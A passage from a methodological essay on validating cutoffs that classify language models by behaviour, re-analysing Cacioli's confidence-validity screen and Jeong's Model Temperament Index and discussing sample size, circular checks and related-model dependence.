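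The sweep does not cover the paper's classes of models. Kang and colleagues call a model a "confident rater" if it ranks at least five places higher on ratings than on the average of the other two tasks, and a "cautious reasoner" if it ranks at least five places lower. They count five models in each class, but the values in their results table give six confident raters and seven cautious reasoners. Raising the cutoff to six places would remove five of these thirteen models, and lowering it to four would add two. Together, these one-place shifts would reclassify seven of the 27 models, even though the models' ranking by pass rate is stable.

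### Strict, default and lenient cutoffs

In *Right Frame, Wrong Rule*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models financial questions that have one correct answer under Islamic rules and another under Western rules. They added cues about the user, such as a name, a city or a request for a Shariah-compliant option. They grouped the models into four tiers, and they call a cue a "lift" for a tier if it produces more Islamic answers without a comparable loss of accuracy, and a "trap" if accuracy falls as well.

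Under the default cutoffs, the share of Islamic answers must rise by at least 5 percentage points and, for a trap, the share of correct answers must also fall by more than 10. The strict cutoffs are 10 and 15 points, and the lenient ones are 3 and 5. The researchers relabelled all 48 cues for each tier at each setting.

| Tier | Lifts (strict / default / lenient) | Traps (strict / default / lenient) |
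|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 26 / 30 / 24 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| Large | 0 / 0 / 0 | 21 / 26 / 29 |
| Midsize | 0 / 3 / 7 | 11 / 19 / 22 |
| Arabic-centric | 0 / 2 / 4 | 17 / 21 / 28 |

The pattern that Elbadry and colleagues describe as invariant, with lifts only in the frontier tier and traps only in the others, holds only at the strict setting. The contrast between the frontier and large tiers holds at all three settings, apart from one frontier trap at the lenient setting. The frequency of traps is less certain, since it doubles from 11 to 22 in the midsize tier. The frontier tier has only three models and the large tier two, so changing the cutoffs cannot show whether the contrast would hold for other models.

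Mo and colleagues put a drug name in the Mixed class unless one explanation of it (its ending, its stem or the whole word) led the next by at least a set margin. Raising that margin from 0.05 to 0.30 mainly moved borderline names into Mixed, which they took as a sign of stability. But a higher margin can only move names into Mixed. The leading explanation stays the same, so the check could not have detected a name switching from "ending" to "whole word".

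### How far to shift and what to report

A researcher should choose the size of the shift before seeing its effect. The shift should be at least one step of the score (0.10 on Jeong's Compliance axis) and at least one or two standard errors. It should also cover the spread of cutoffs produced by leaving out models or using another reasonable rule. If the errors in the score and the cutoff are roughly independent, with standard errors s and c, the distance between the score and the cutoff has a standard error of √(s² + c²). For example, standard errors of 0.16 for the score and 0.10 for the cutoff combine to 0.19.

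The researcher should also say in advance what would count as failure, such as a reclassification rate above 10 per cent, and how they would respond, such as by dropping the labels.

The report should give the reclassification rate for each cutoff and each direction. For Jeong's Sociality axis, the rate is 20 per cent when the cutoffs rise by 0.05 and 40 per cent when they fall. The report should also show how often each model keeps its class, because models can differ widely. In the recalculation above, models keep their codes in 73 per cent of the shifts on average, but exaone3.5 keeps its code in all of them and deepseek-r1 in half.

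The report should then say which conclusions change. Jeong uses Mistral and smollm2 as an example of two models that differ in size but share a temperament. They have the same code in the printed table and when the published cutoffs are lowered by 0.05, but different codes when the cutoffs are applied as published or raised by 0.05. Shifting the cutoffs does not affect the finding that the four axes are largely independent, because that finding is based on the scores.

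## A classification of twenty models that was re-analysed and corrected

Moving a cutoff changes the models' labels but not their scores, so it can't reveal that the scores are wrong. For example, the verdicts from a screen that Cacioli published in April 2026 passed several checks, including a sweep of one of the main cutoffs, although the data contained recording and grading mistakes. Cacioli corrected the screen in November.

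### How the screen works

The screen tests whether a model's confidence gives any indication of which of its answers are right. Developers use confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a person, but they can't do this if the model is equally confident about everything. Cacioli borrowed the idea from clinical personality questionnaires, which include validity scales. Clinicians use these scales to identify people who, for example, agree with every statement, before interpreting their other answers.

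Twenty models from six developers answered 524 questions and chose, for each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. Keeping an answer counts as high confidence and withdrawing it as low confidence. Four counts then summarise each model. These are the counts for Claude Haiku 4.5, worked out from the rates in Cacioli's corrected results:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 327 | 19 |
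| Withdrawn | 78 | 28 |

The error-keeping rate, L, is the share of wrong answers that the model keeps, which is 19/47 = 0.404 for Haiku. The withdrawal rate, Fp, is the share of correct answers that it withdraws, which is 78/405 = 0.193. The contrast, Fp − (1 − L), is the withdrawal rate for correct answers minus the withdrawal rate for wrong ones. Haiku's contrast is −0.403, so it withdraws wrong answers much more often than correct ones. A contrast of zero means that withdrawals give no information about whether an answer is correct, and a positive contrast means that the model withdraws correct answers more often than wrong ones.

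In the April version, a model was Invalid if L was at least 0.95, Fp was at least 0.50, or the contrast was positive. Cacioli defends these cutoffs by the signal's purpose. A model that keeps 19 of every 20 errors gives almost no warning of its mistakes, whatever other models do. The cutoffs therefore don't depend on gaps in the sample, unlike those of the Model Temperament Index.

Cacioli also used cutoffs at 1.5 and 2 standard deviations from the sample mean, and these do depend on which models are in the sample. For twelve of the models in the corrected results, the mean Fp plus two standard deviations is 0.32. Adding one model with an Fp of 0.95 would raise that cutoff to 0.68, so a single extreme model could leave others with high but less extreme scores below the cutoff.

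The data influenced the fixed part of the screen too. Cacioli had considered another warning sign, the share of responses that fall in a model's more common category. At a cutoff of 0.95 it flagged eleven of the twenty models, but in six of those confidence was clearly related to correctness, so Cacioli stopped treating it as a reason to call a model Invalid. This was sensible, because an accurate model that keeps most of its answers will exceed 0.95. But Cacioli then used the same twenty models to show that the screen worked.

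### The April verdicts

The April version, which Cacioli has since replaced, classified four models as Invalid, two as Indeterminate and fourteen as Valid. DeepSeek-R1 looked the worst because it appeared to withdraw 95 per cent of its correct answers and keep 92 per cent of its wrong ones. Qwen 80B Think kept 38 of its 39 errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an L of 0.967. Gemma 3 1B was Invalid only because its contrast was slightly positive, at 0.028.

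Cacioli supported these verdicts in three ways. Moving the L cutoff between 0.93 and 0.97 left the same four models Invalid. The correlation between keeping an answer and the answer being correct averaged 0.18 in the other sixteen models and −0.20 in the Invalid ones (Cohen's d = 2.17), and the difference remained when any one model was left out. The verdicts also predicted AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The Valid and Invalid groups differed in AUROC by d = 2.81, and the median d was 1.77 when Cacioli repeated the test on random halves of the data.

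The two group comparisons were circular, because both outcomes come from the same four counts as the verdicts. If p is the share of answers that are correct and k the share that the model keeps, then:

correlation = −contrast × √[p(1 − p) / (k(1 − k))]

For Haiku the square root is 0.72, and 0.403 × 0.72 gives 0.290, the correlation in Cacioli's corrected results. The correlation always has the opposite sign to the contrast, so a model classed as Invalid because its contrast is positive must have a negative correlation. The April version described the correlation as a separate check that could not be derived from the other measures.

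AUROC is just as closely tied to the contrast. When answers are either kept or withdrawn, it equals (1 − contrast)/2. DeepSeek-R1's April contrast of 0.868 gives 0.066, the AUROC that Cacioli reported. The November version acknowledges that the criterion was not external, because it came from the same items and responses as the screen.

### What the re-analysis found

The most serious mistake concerned DeepSeek-R1. The model declined to answer in 71 responses, and the data recorded these as wrong answers given with high confidence. In the April figures, R1 had 77 errors and an L of 0.922, which means 71 confident errors, so the declines account for all 71.

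If we remove those 71 responses from the April counts, six errors remain, and R1 kept none of them. Its contrast falls from 0.87 to −0.05, and the correlation between keeping and correctness rises from −0.80 to 0.03. The counts no longer support the claim that R1's confidence was inverted. Cacioli (2026) also withdraws the claim in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, a larger study of confidence in 33 models.

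R1 still withdrew about 95 per cent of its correct answers in the April data, far beyond the Fp cutoff. The screen would therefore classify it as Invalid even without the inversion, but the practical advice would change. A developer could use a strongly inverted signal by swapping high and low confidence, which turns an AUROC of 0.066 into 0.934, but no similar fix works for a model that withdraws nearly everything.

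Cacioli also found faulty grading in one of the six groups of questions. The error counts and accuracies in the corrected results imply 452 graded questions per model, instead of 524. Grading mistakes tend to push L in one direction because most models keep most of their correct answers, so a correct answer marked wrong will usually count as a confident error.

The published counts fit this explanation. Claude Haiku, Claude Opus, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen Coder together have 33 fewer errors in the corrected results than in the April results, and 30 of those 33 had counted as confident errors. Haiku's L fell from 0.509 to 0.404. Gemma 3 1B's contrast changed from 0.028 to −0.106, and its verdict from Invalid to Valid.

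Such mistakes are common in the software that runs and scores benchmarks. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of these programs, found that 43.3 per cent of the reported problems classed as algorithmic errors arose in the scoring of individual answers. One program identified the answers meaning "unknown" by fixed positions in a list, and it silently misclassified more than 8,000 answers on a dataset with a different layout.

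*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) shows that grading mistakes can also change which confidence rule looks best. In its example, exact matching, which accepts an answer only if its wording matches the reference, rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. The rejections were mostly because the answers were paraphrases or incomplete lists, or because the reference was partly wrong. Each rejected correct answer favoured whichever rule had given it lower confidence, so the ranking of two rules could reverse even though neither had changed.

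After the corrections, Cacioli's screen classifies one model as Invalid, four as Indeterminate and fifteen as Valid.

### Why the L sweep still changes nothing

Cacioli repeated the sweep of the L cutoff on the corrected data, and again no verdict changed. This is weak evidence that the classification is robust, because the L cutoff no longer decides any verdict.

Two models have an L above 0.95 in the corrected results. A model is Invalid on this ground only if the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its L also lies entirely above 0.90. Neither model's interval does, so both are Indeterminate. If the cutoff were raised above their scores, both would still be Indeterminate under a different rule, because the interval for each model's contrast includes zero. Cacioli could remove the L cutoff altogether and get the same twenty verdicts.

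In April, the range of the sweep had a similar effect. Only one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.967, had an L between 0.93 and 0.97. When the cutoff rose above 0.967, the model was still Invalid because its contrast was 0.001 and any positive contrast counted. Two other Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an L of 0.923, just below the lowest cutoff Cacioli tried. Both would have exceeded a cutoff of 0.92.

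The plateau was also narrow compared with the steps in which L can change. Gemini 3 Flash made only 26 errors and kept 24 of them. If it had kept one more, its L would have been 0.962, above the cutoff. Qwen 80B Think made 39 errors, and withdrawing one more of them would have lowered its L to 0.949, below the cutoff.

### How many errors a verdict needs

L is calculated only from wrong answers, so a test with hundreds of questions may say little about it. Cacioli now states that it takes between 35 and 139 errors to certify that a model has blanket confidence. These numbers follow from the Wilson interval. Its lower limit is above 0.90 only if the number of errors, n, satisfies:

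n > 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / (L − 0.90)²

The numerator is 0.346. If the model keeps every error, L is 1 and n must exceed 34.6, so 35 errors are enough. If the model withdraws only one error, it needs 53 errors in total. If L is 0.95, n must exceed 138.3, so the model needs at least 139 errors.

Qwen 80B Think had 39 errors in April and withdrew one of them, which gives an interval from 0.869 to 0.997. In the April text, Cacioli described the lower limit as above 0.90 and classified the model as Invalid. Under the paper's own rule, the model should have been classified as Indeterminate.

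Another April rule required at least five responses in each of the table's four cells, one of which counts withdrawn errors. A model that keeps 95 per cent of its errors has to make 100 errors before it withdraws five. Qwen 80B Think had withdrawn one, so under this rule it should not have received a verdict.

More accurate models need longer tests because they make fewer errors. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each made 28 errors in the corrected data. Even if either model had kept all 28, the lower limit for L would have been 0.88, too low for an Invalid verdict. A model with 95 per cent accuracy needs about 700 questions to produce 35 errors and 2,780 to produce 139. A model with 99 per cent accuracy needs five times as many.

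The shortage of errors also makes the verdicts unstable. Cacioli reclassified the models on random halves of the data, and only six of the twenty verdicts stayed the same in at least 90 per cent of these half-samples. The test is somewhat harsh, because a half-sample contains about half as many errors and its intervals are about 1.4 times as wide. Some verdicts probably changed only because the smaller sample couldn't support a definite one. Still, most of the verdicts depend on having nearly all the available data.

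### What each check could have caught

The table compares the April checks, and some that could have been added, by the faults they are able to detect.

| Check | Fault it could reveal | Could it reveal the declines or the faulty grading? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the L cutoff | A verdict that depends on the exact cutoff | No, the responses and grades stay the same |
| Leaving out one model | A group difference that comes from one model | Only indirectly, by drawing attention to R1 |
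| Splitting the data in half | A difference due to chance in the choice of questions | No, both halves can contain the same faults |
| Simulated response patterns | A mistake in the formulas or rules | No, the check uses no real responses |
| Smaller random samples | A verdict based on too few errors | No, the faults recur in the samples |
| Reading the original responses | A decline recorded as an answer | Yes, the declines |
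| Grading some answers again independently | A correct answer marked wrong | Yes, the faulty grading |
| Testing against a separate outcome | A circular criterion | Only if different software or people score the outcome |

Leaving out R1 could have revealed a problem if Cacioli had looked at the group means. Without R1, the difference between the mean correlations falls from 0.38 to 0.18, so one model accounted for more than half of it. But R1 also accounted for most of the spread within the Invalid group. Removing it reduces the spread by a larger proportion than the difference, so d rises from 2.17 to about 3.1, which would make the result look stronger to a reader who checked only d.

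Testing smaller samples did not reveal R1's recording mistake either. In April, Cacioli drew samples of between 20 and 300 questions, and R1 was classed as Invalid in all of them. In contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict stayed the same in only 53 per cent of samples of 300. R1 had the most stable verdict because its recording mistake, the worst of any model's, was systematic and so recurred in every large enough sample.

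The simulated response patterns exposed a weakness in the rules. Cacioli invented eight ways of responding, such as keeping every answer, and reported that the screen classified all of them correctly. But one pattern passed as Valid even though it kept 80 per cent of answers at random, which carries no information about correctness. Cacioli noted that the correlation would reveal the problem. This pattern would usually no longer pass under the rule that a model is Indeterminate if the interval for its contrast includes zero.

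Reading the responses would have been the most direct way to find the declines. R1's April figures were odd enough to justify doing so, since the model seemed to keep 71 of 77 wrong answers but only 24 of 447 correct ones. Checking those 71 responses by hand would have taken an afternoon at most.

A similar mistake affected the *Atlas*. The software that extracted confidence ratings from the responses had itself supplied 980 of the values for GPT-oss-120B, covering about two thirds of the study's 1,500 questions. Cacioli has removed these values and describes the model's original profile as an artefact of them. Changing the cutoff could not have separated them from ratings the model actually gave.

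### Other questions and other ways of asking

Cacioli also tried the screen on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Here the models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, so Cacioli had to choose a point separating high confidence from low before calculating L or Fp, and the verdicts depend on that choice.

If a model rarely gives a number below 50, a cut at 50 puts nearly all its answers in the high category. L is then close to 1, and Cacioli found that most models fail the screen. A cut at the model's own median puts about half of its answers in the low category, unless many share the same value. L can then reach 0.95 only if almost all the model's errors are in the upper half, so blanket confidence becomes hard to detect. In the superseded April results, which used the median, the three clearest Invalid models all became Valid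 on MMLU.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applied the early screen, with a cut at 50, to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that had not been used to develop it. The models answered 524 trivia questions, and all seven were classified as Invalid. The prediction, made before the data were collected, was that at least four would be, which is better evidence than an explanation found afterwards. However, on average 91.7 per cent of the confidence ratings were at the top of the scale, so the cut at 50 made failure very likely. Another cut might have changed some verdicts, but the ratings varied too little for any cut to recover much information.

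The same paper also collected confidence as one of ten named categories instead of a number. With this format, accuracy dropped below 5 per cent in six of the seven models, so the change disrupted the answers themselves.

Changing the questions also affected the verdicts. Cacioli compared the results from two samples of MMLU questions, and agreement ranged from 65 to 90 per cent. Two sets of verdicts will agree fairly often by chance if most models are Valid in both. With one Invalid, four Indeterminate and fifteen Valid models in each set, unrelated verdicts would agree for about 60 per cent of models, so agreement of 65 per cent is poor and 90 per cent is good.

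The models' results with the keep-or-withdraw question were almost unrelated to their results with stated confidence (rank correlation −0.07). The *Atlas* gives examples of models that failed the keep-or-withdraw screen, or that it could not certify, but that separated right from wrong answers well when they stated their confidence as a number. Three Gemma 3 models showed the opposite pattern.

The screen can still be useful despite poor agreement between formats, but a verdict of "invalid" applies only to one model's confidence when asked in one way about one set of questions. Cacioli had said in April that validity was not a fixed property of a model. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) similarly concludes that confidence thresholds may fail when the prompt changes, and it recommends checking confidence under the prompt that the deployed system will use.

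Some findings about groups of models are more reliable than the classifications of individual models. In the *Atlas*, confidence separated right from wrong answers best on applied and professional questions, with an average AUROC of 0.750, and this subject group ranked first in every bootstrap resample. Individual models' profiles across the six subject groups were much less consistent, with a median correlation of 0.16 between two halves of the data.

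The November version of the screen lists the changes to its rules and corrects its earlier claims one by one. Cacioli also states that the revised rules were finalised on the same data they now classify and still have to be tested on held-out data. Until then, the corrected count of one Invalid, four Indeterminate and fifteen Valid models describes only these twenty models and does not estimate how well the rules would classify others.

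## Testing cutoffs on models that did not shape them

Jeong and Cacioli both acknowledge that their cutoffs still need testing on models that played no part in setting them. Such a test is informative only if the researcher predicts a result that would be unlikely if the models did not fall into classes. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of the Model Temperament Index on new models.

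### What to settle before the test

The researcher first freezes the whole labelling procedure, including the prompts, system settings, scoring rules, cutoffs, and treatment of refusals and unreadable responses. The safest way is to publish a program that converts responses into labels, because a written description can leave choices open. For example, Jeong's published Reactivity scores don't match the written scoring rule, and several of the published codes don't follow from the cutoffs. Anyone who tests the index must therefore decide which version to use before seeing the new scores.

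The researcher next names the new models or a rule for picking them, such as the first model that each of twenty listed developers releases after a certain date. A rule stops the researcher from dropping models that don't fit the prediction. Before running the test, the researcher publishes the prediction and the result that would count as failure. Anyone who adjusts a cutoff after seeing the results has added the new models to the derivation sample and needs another set to test the adjusted cutoff.

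A large score gap between the high and low classes in new models proves nothing, even with frozen cutoffs, because any cut through a single bell curve separates new cases just as it separates old ones. Cohen's d between the two classes is 2.42 even if the cutoff falls one standard deviation above the mean of the new population.

### Predicting a nearly empty band

If the classes are real and well separated, few new models should score between them. The Sociality axis shows how to test this prediction.

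Jeong's Mixed band on this axis runs from 0.15 to 0.25, and the ten observed scores run from 0.12 to 0.377. The band therefore covers 39 per cent of the observed range (0.10/0.257). If there were no classes and every score in that range were equally likely, each new model would have a 39 per cent chance of falling in the band. The probability that ten independent new models would all miss it is (1 − 0.389)¹⁰, or 0.7 per cent, so an empty band would be strong evidence against an even spread.

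Other reasonable assumptions give similar figures. Ten scores from a uniform population cover 9/11 of its range on average. Widening the range to allow for this lowers the band's share to 32 per cent and raises the chance of an empty band to about 2 per cent. A bell curve with the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores gives a share of 35 per cent and a 1.3 per cent chance of an empty band.

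However, the existing scores give little reason to expect an empty band, since mistral (0.182) and phi4-mini (0.22) are already in it. If scores were spread evenly, two or fewer of ten models would fall in the band about 19 per cent of the time. If the band holds a tenth or a fifth of all models, ten new ones will probably be too few to rule out an even spread. The table gives the largest number of models that can fall in the band with the test still rejecting an even spread at the 5 per cent level.

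| New models | Most allowed in the band | Chance of passing under an even spread | Chance of passing if the band holds 10% of models | Chance of passing if it holds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.7% | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 3 | 2.0% | 87% | 41% |
| 30 | 6 | 2.3% | 97% | 61% |

The prediction should also require a minimum number of models on each side of the band. If every new model scored above 0.25, the band would be empty, but the scores would show only one group. The test needs enough prompts to make the measurement error much smaller than the band. Otherwise, errors could put models from two real classes inside it.

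### Predicting a separate outcome

The researcher can also predict that the class will be related to a separately measured outcome, and that the label will improve on the prediction from the score alone.

Testing a cutoff on new models takes many of them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation between a score and an outcome, a study needs about 29 independent models if the correlation is 0.5 and about 85 if it is 0.3. Showing that the label adds information beyond the score is harder. If scores are normally distributed, a label from a median split has a correlation of 0.80 with the score, so only 36 per cent of the variation in the label is separate from the score. Detecting an effect of the label alongside the score therefore takes nearly three times as many models as detecting an equally large effect of the label alone.

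Four of Jeong's ten models had also played games against other agents, which provided a separate outcome to compare with their codes. In a game of trust, the two models whose printed code was Solitary, llama3.1 and mistral, cooperated 71 and 100 per cent of the time. The two Connected models, exaone3.5 and qwen3, cooperated 100 and 65 per cent of the time. The correlation between Sociality and cooperation was −0.12, but four models are too few to show whether the two are related. Jeong suggests that sociality towards users and towards other agents may be different traits, and describes the broader match between the codes and the games as narrative and post hoc.

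### How many new models

Even if an external criterion shows that all n new models got the right label, the true error rate could be above zero. Its upper 95 per cent bound is the rate at which all n models would be labelled correctly only 5 per cent of the time, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| New models | Upper bound with no errors | Upper bound with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
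| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |

A label that is correct for all ten models tested could still be wrong for one in four models in general. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* advises researchers with very few independent models to treat their results as descriptions of those models only.

### Why related models count for less

These bounds assume that the models are independent. The design effect applies to related models too: n models in families of m, with a correlation of ρ between scores in the same family, are worth about

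n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. Twenty models in five families of four, with ρ = 0.6, are worth 20/2.8, or about seven. If all twenty labels were right, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 34 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for twenty independent models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cautions that putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent cases gives only an approximation, and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

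A ρ of 0.6 is plausible for some behaviours. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026), 18 models from six developers completed short passages by choosing among options that ranged, for example, from independent judgement to deference. Bosnjakovic divided the spread of the developers' averages by the spread of models within a developer. The ratio ranged from 0.84 for false balance (giving both sides equal weight regardless of the evidence) to 2.09 for moral sycophancy. With about three models per developer, these ratios correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. At those values, the twenty models in the example would be equivalent to between eleven and six independent models.

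These estimates are rough, because there were only six developers and some developers' models were more alike than others'. Anthropic's three models differed by at most 0.05 points on the five-point scale for false balance. Meta's differed by as much as 0.89, mainly because one small model scored far above the other two.

Studies of wrong answers also find that models resemble each other, but they measure agreement on individual questions and so do not give the ρ needed here. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' results across questions averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models from seven families, which makes their votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation,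 adding more models could not raise the total above 2.6. Shared difficulty explained little of the correlation, which fell to an average of 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar degree.

Models from different developers can also resemble each other closely. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between related and unrelated models in how closely their errors were correlated. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models did. Taking one model from each developer therefore doesn't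 guarantee an independent sample.

Models' outputs may reveal similarities that their developers' names do not. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used file compression to estimate how much structure 38 models' open-ended responses had in common. Pairs with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on ten other benchmarks, although the association was modest (−0.22). They computed confidence intervals by resampling the 38 models instead of the 703 pairs, because each model appears in 37 pairs.

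A validation study should therefore include few models from any one family, add families that were not in the derivation sample, and report results by family. A new version of gemma may score close to gemma2 and gemma3 simply because it is related to them, so it is a weaker test of Jeong's cutoffs than a model from a new family.

### New generations of models

Even well-chosen cutoffs can become outdated as developers replace their models. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,803 records of 80 models working as agents, adjusting for the task and the surrounding software. They summarised the models' behaviour in six factors, five of which were significantly correlated with release date. Newer models stated their plans more often (r = 0.42) and scored lower on a factor called "responsible" (r = −0.68), which reflects language that addresses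 the reader, such as "we", "please" and "thanks".

A correlation of −0.68 between scores and release dates is enough to make a cutoff nearly useless. Suppose the two follow a joint normal distribution, and a researcher sets the cutoff at the median score of the older half of the models. Half of the older models score above it, but only about a tenth of the newer ones do.

Bosnjakovic also found that in 26 of 30 comparisons between major versions, the newer model scored lower on sycophancy and similar faults, whereas minor updates showed no such pattern. The 30 comparisons come from only four pairs of models, so they are weaker evidence of a general trend than 30 independent comparisons would be.

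If frozen cutoffs fail on new models, the classes may never have existed or the population may have changed. Researchers can help distinguish these explanations by testing two groups of models outside the derivation sample, one released at about the same time as that sample and one released later. If the cutoffs fail only in the later group, they are probably outdated. Retesting a few of the original models would show whether the measurement has changed.

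### Splitting the existing sample

A researcher without new models can set some existing ones aside before choosing the cutoffs. With ten models, this leaves very little data for choosing the cutoffs or for testing them. If the researcher sets the cutoffs using five models and they then classify the other five correctly, the upper bound on the error rate is still 45 per cent.

Cross-validation uses the models more efficiently than setting some aside only for testing. The researcher leaves out one model, chooses the cutoff from the others, labels the omitted model and repeats this for every model. The researcher has to choose the cutoff again in each round, because otherwise the omitted model would influence its own label.

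We can try this on the Model Temperament Index by placing a single cutoff in the widest gap each time. On Sociality, nine of the ten models get the same label as in the full sample. The exception is mistral. Without it, the widest gap runs from 0.139 to 0.22, and mistral's score is just above the new cutoff of 0.18.

Nine of ten labels also stay the same on Reactivity, but this agreement is misleading. Cross-validation labels only the model left out in each round, so it doesn't count the five other models that change class when the base version of llama3.1 is left out. The researcher should therefore report how far the cutoff moves as well as how many labels agree. Agreement shows only that the procedure is consistent, since the original labels may be wrong.

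Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, describe a related method for choosing the number of groups, k, in a cluster analysis. They divide the cases into two samples and form k groups in each. For each group in the second sample, they calculate the share of pairs of cases that the group centres from the first sample would also put together. The lowest of these shares is the prediction strength. They suggest choosing the largest k with a prediction strength above about 0.8.

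Prediction strength can indicate two groups where none exist, because k-means reliably splits evenly spread scores near the middle. With two samples of 200 scores from a uniform population, the prediction strength for two groups will exceed 0.8 more than 90% of the time.

Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix (2022), in *Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data*, distinguish between applying the original groups to new data and repeating the clustering method on it. For behavioural classes, applying the original cutoffs unchanged tests the cutoffs themselves, while repeating the method shows whether another researcher who followed the same procedure would arrive at similar ones. The same validation sample can be used for both if the researcher finishes testing the original cutoffs before deriving new ones.

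Splitting the prompts is easier, but it tests only the measurement. If both halves of the prompts give each model the same label, the labels are reliable for those models, but this does not show where other models would score. Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis, leaving out each of 12 types of task in turn. This shows whether the factors depend on one type of task, though the 80 models still came from the same sample.

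### The held-out models in ARCH-B

Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026), in *ARCH-B*, used new models to check for circularity in a benchmark that asks models to match photographs, floor plans and other drawings of the same building. To build the benchmark, they screened 2,200 candidate questions with four models and kept only those that at most two models answered correctly. Checking these by hand left 354 questions, each with four options.

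The questions might have been difficult only for the four screening models. Parikh and García del Castillo y López therefore grouped the questions by how many screening models had answered correctly, and calculated the other models' accuracy in each group.

| Screening models correct | Questions | Accuracy of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 33 | 28.65% |
| 1 of 4 | 77 | 41.38% |
| 2 of 4 | 244 | 59.02% |

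The order held, so the difficulty was not specific to the screening models. Testing other models is a better check than retesting the screening models on questions selected for their mistakes. The four screening models gave 565 correct answers to these questions during screening (see table), but three of them gave 645 in the final evaluation. Some of the original mistakes were probably due to chance, although changes to the set-up may also have contributed to the increase.

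The new models were not very independent of the old ones. Of the 22 models behind the accuracy figures, 20 came from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, which had also supplied three of the four screening models. The other two came from xAI, which had supplied none. The test also concerns question difficulty, which can vary smoothly, and doesn't show that questions or models fall into distinct classes.

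### A stable questionnaire that did not predict behaviour

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested a set of scores against a separate outcome. Contreras preregistered the study, listed later deviations and treated added analyses as exploratory. The 25 models, from 17 developers, each answered 300 questions about their own behaviour 30 times. The answers gave five continuous factors (responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity), and Contreras didn't divide the models into classes.

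Contreras derived the factors separately from the first 15 runs and the other 15, and the two sets had a similarity of at least 0.957 on a scale where 0.95 counts as equivalent. But the same models had answered the same questions in both halves, so this mainly shows that they answer consistently. Contreras also ran a harder test, leaving out one developer's models at a time. Between 90 and 100 per cent of the questions stayed with their original factor, but the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models (similarity 0.611).

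For the separate outcome, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all of these responses, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The two sets of ratings agreed moderately well (average correlation 0.51), so the models differed in ways that observers could recognise. But the questionnaire scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.18). The human ratings of guardedness were the most reliable, yet their correlation with the questionnaire scores was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with 25 models its interval was −0.18 to 0.70.

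The correlation also depended on who rated the behaviour. For responsiveness, the questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who had used only language models as judges might have concluded that the questionnaire predicted this behaviour reasonably well. Jeong's index mostly scores behaviour directly, so it may predict other behaviour better than a questionnaire does, but its classes have not yet had a comparable test.

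## Cutoffs set by theory or purpose, and scores reported without classes

A researcher who cannot test cutoffs on new models can still avoid circularity by basing the cutoffs on something other than the scores, such as a logical boundary, the consequences of a decision or a separate reference group. The researcher can also publish the scores without classes, which keeps the information that labels discard but loses some of the advantages of classes.

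### Why researchers use classes

Many decisions are yes or no. *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split* (Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a physician who knows that symptoms vary in degree but has to either prescribe a treatment or not. A company likewise either deploys a model or doesn't. Iacobucci and colleagues add that readers understand a difference between two groups more easily than a regression line, and that many theories are about types of people.

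Researchers seldom give such reasons in print. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, checked 958 articles in three psychology journals. Of these, 110 had split a continuous measure in two, and only 22 of those explained why. DeCoster, Iselin and Gallucci (2009), in *A Conceptual and Empirical Examination of Justifications for Dichotomization*, had to contact 66 researchers to learn their reasons.

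### How much information a split loses

If a score and an outcome both follow bell curves, splitting the score at the median reduces their correlation to 79.8 per cent of its original size. The share of variation explained falls to 64 per cent of its original value (0.798²), so a study needs about 1.6 times as many cases to detect the same relation. For a behavioural score, that means 47 independent models instead of 29 if the true correlation with the outcome is 0.5, and 135 instead of 85 if it is 0.3.

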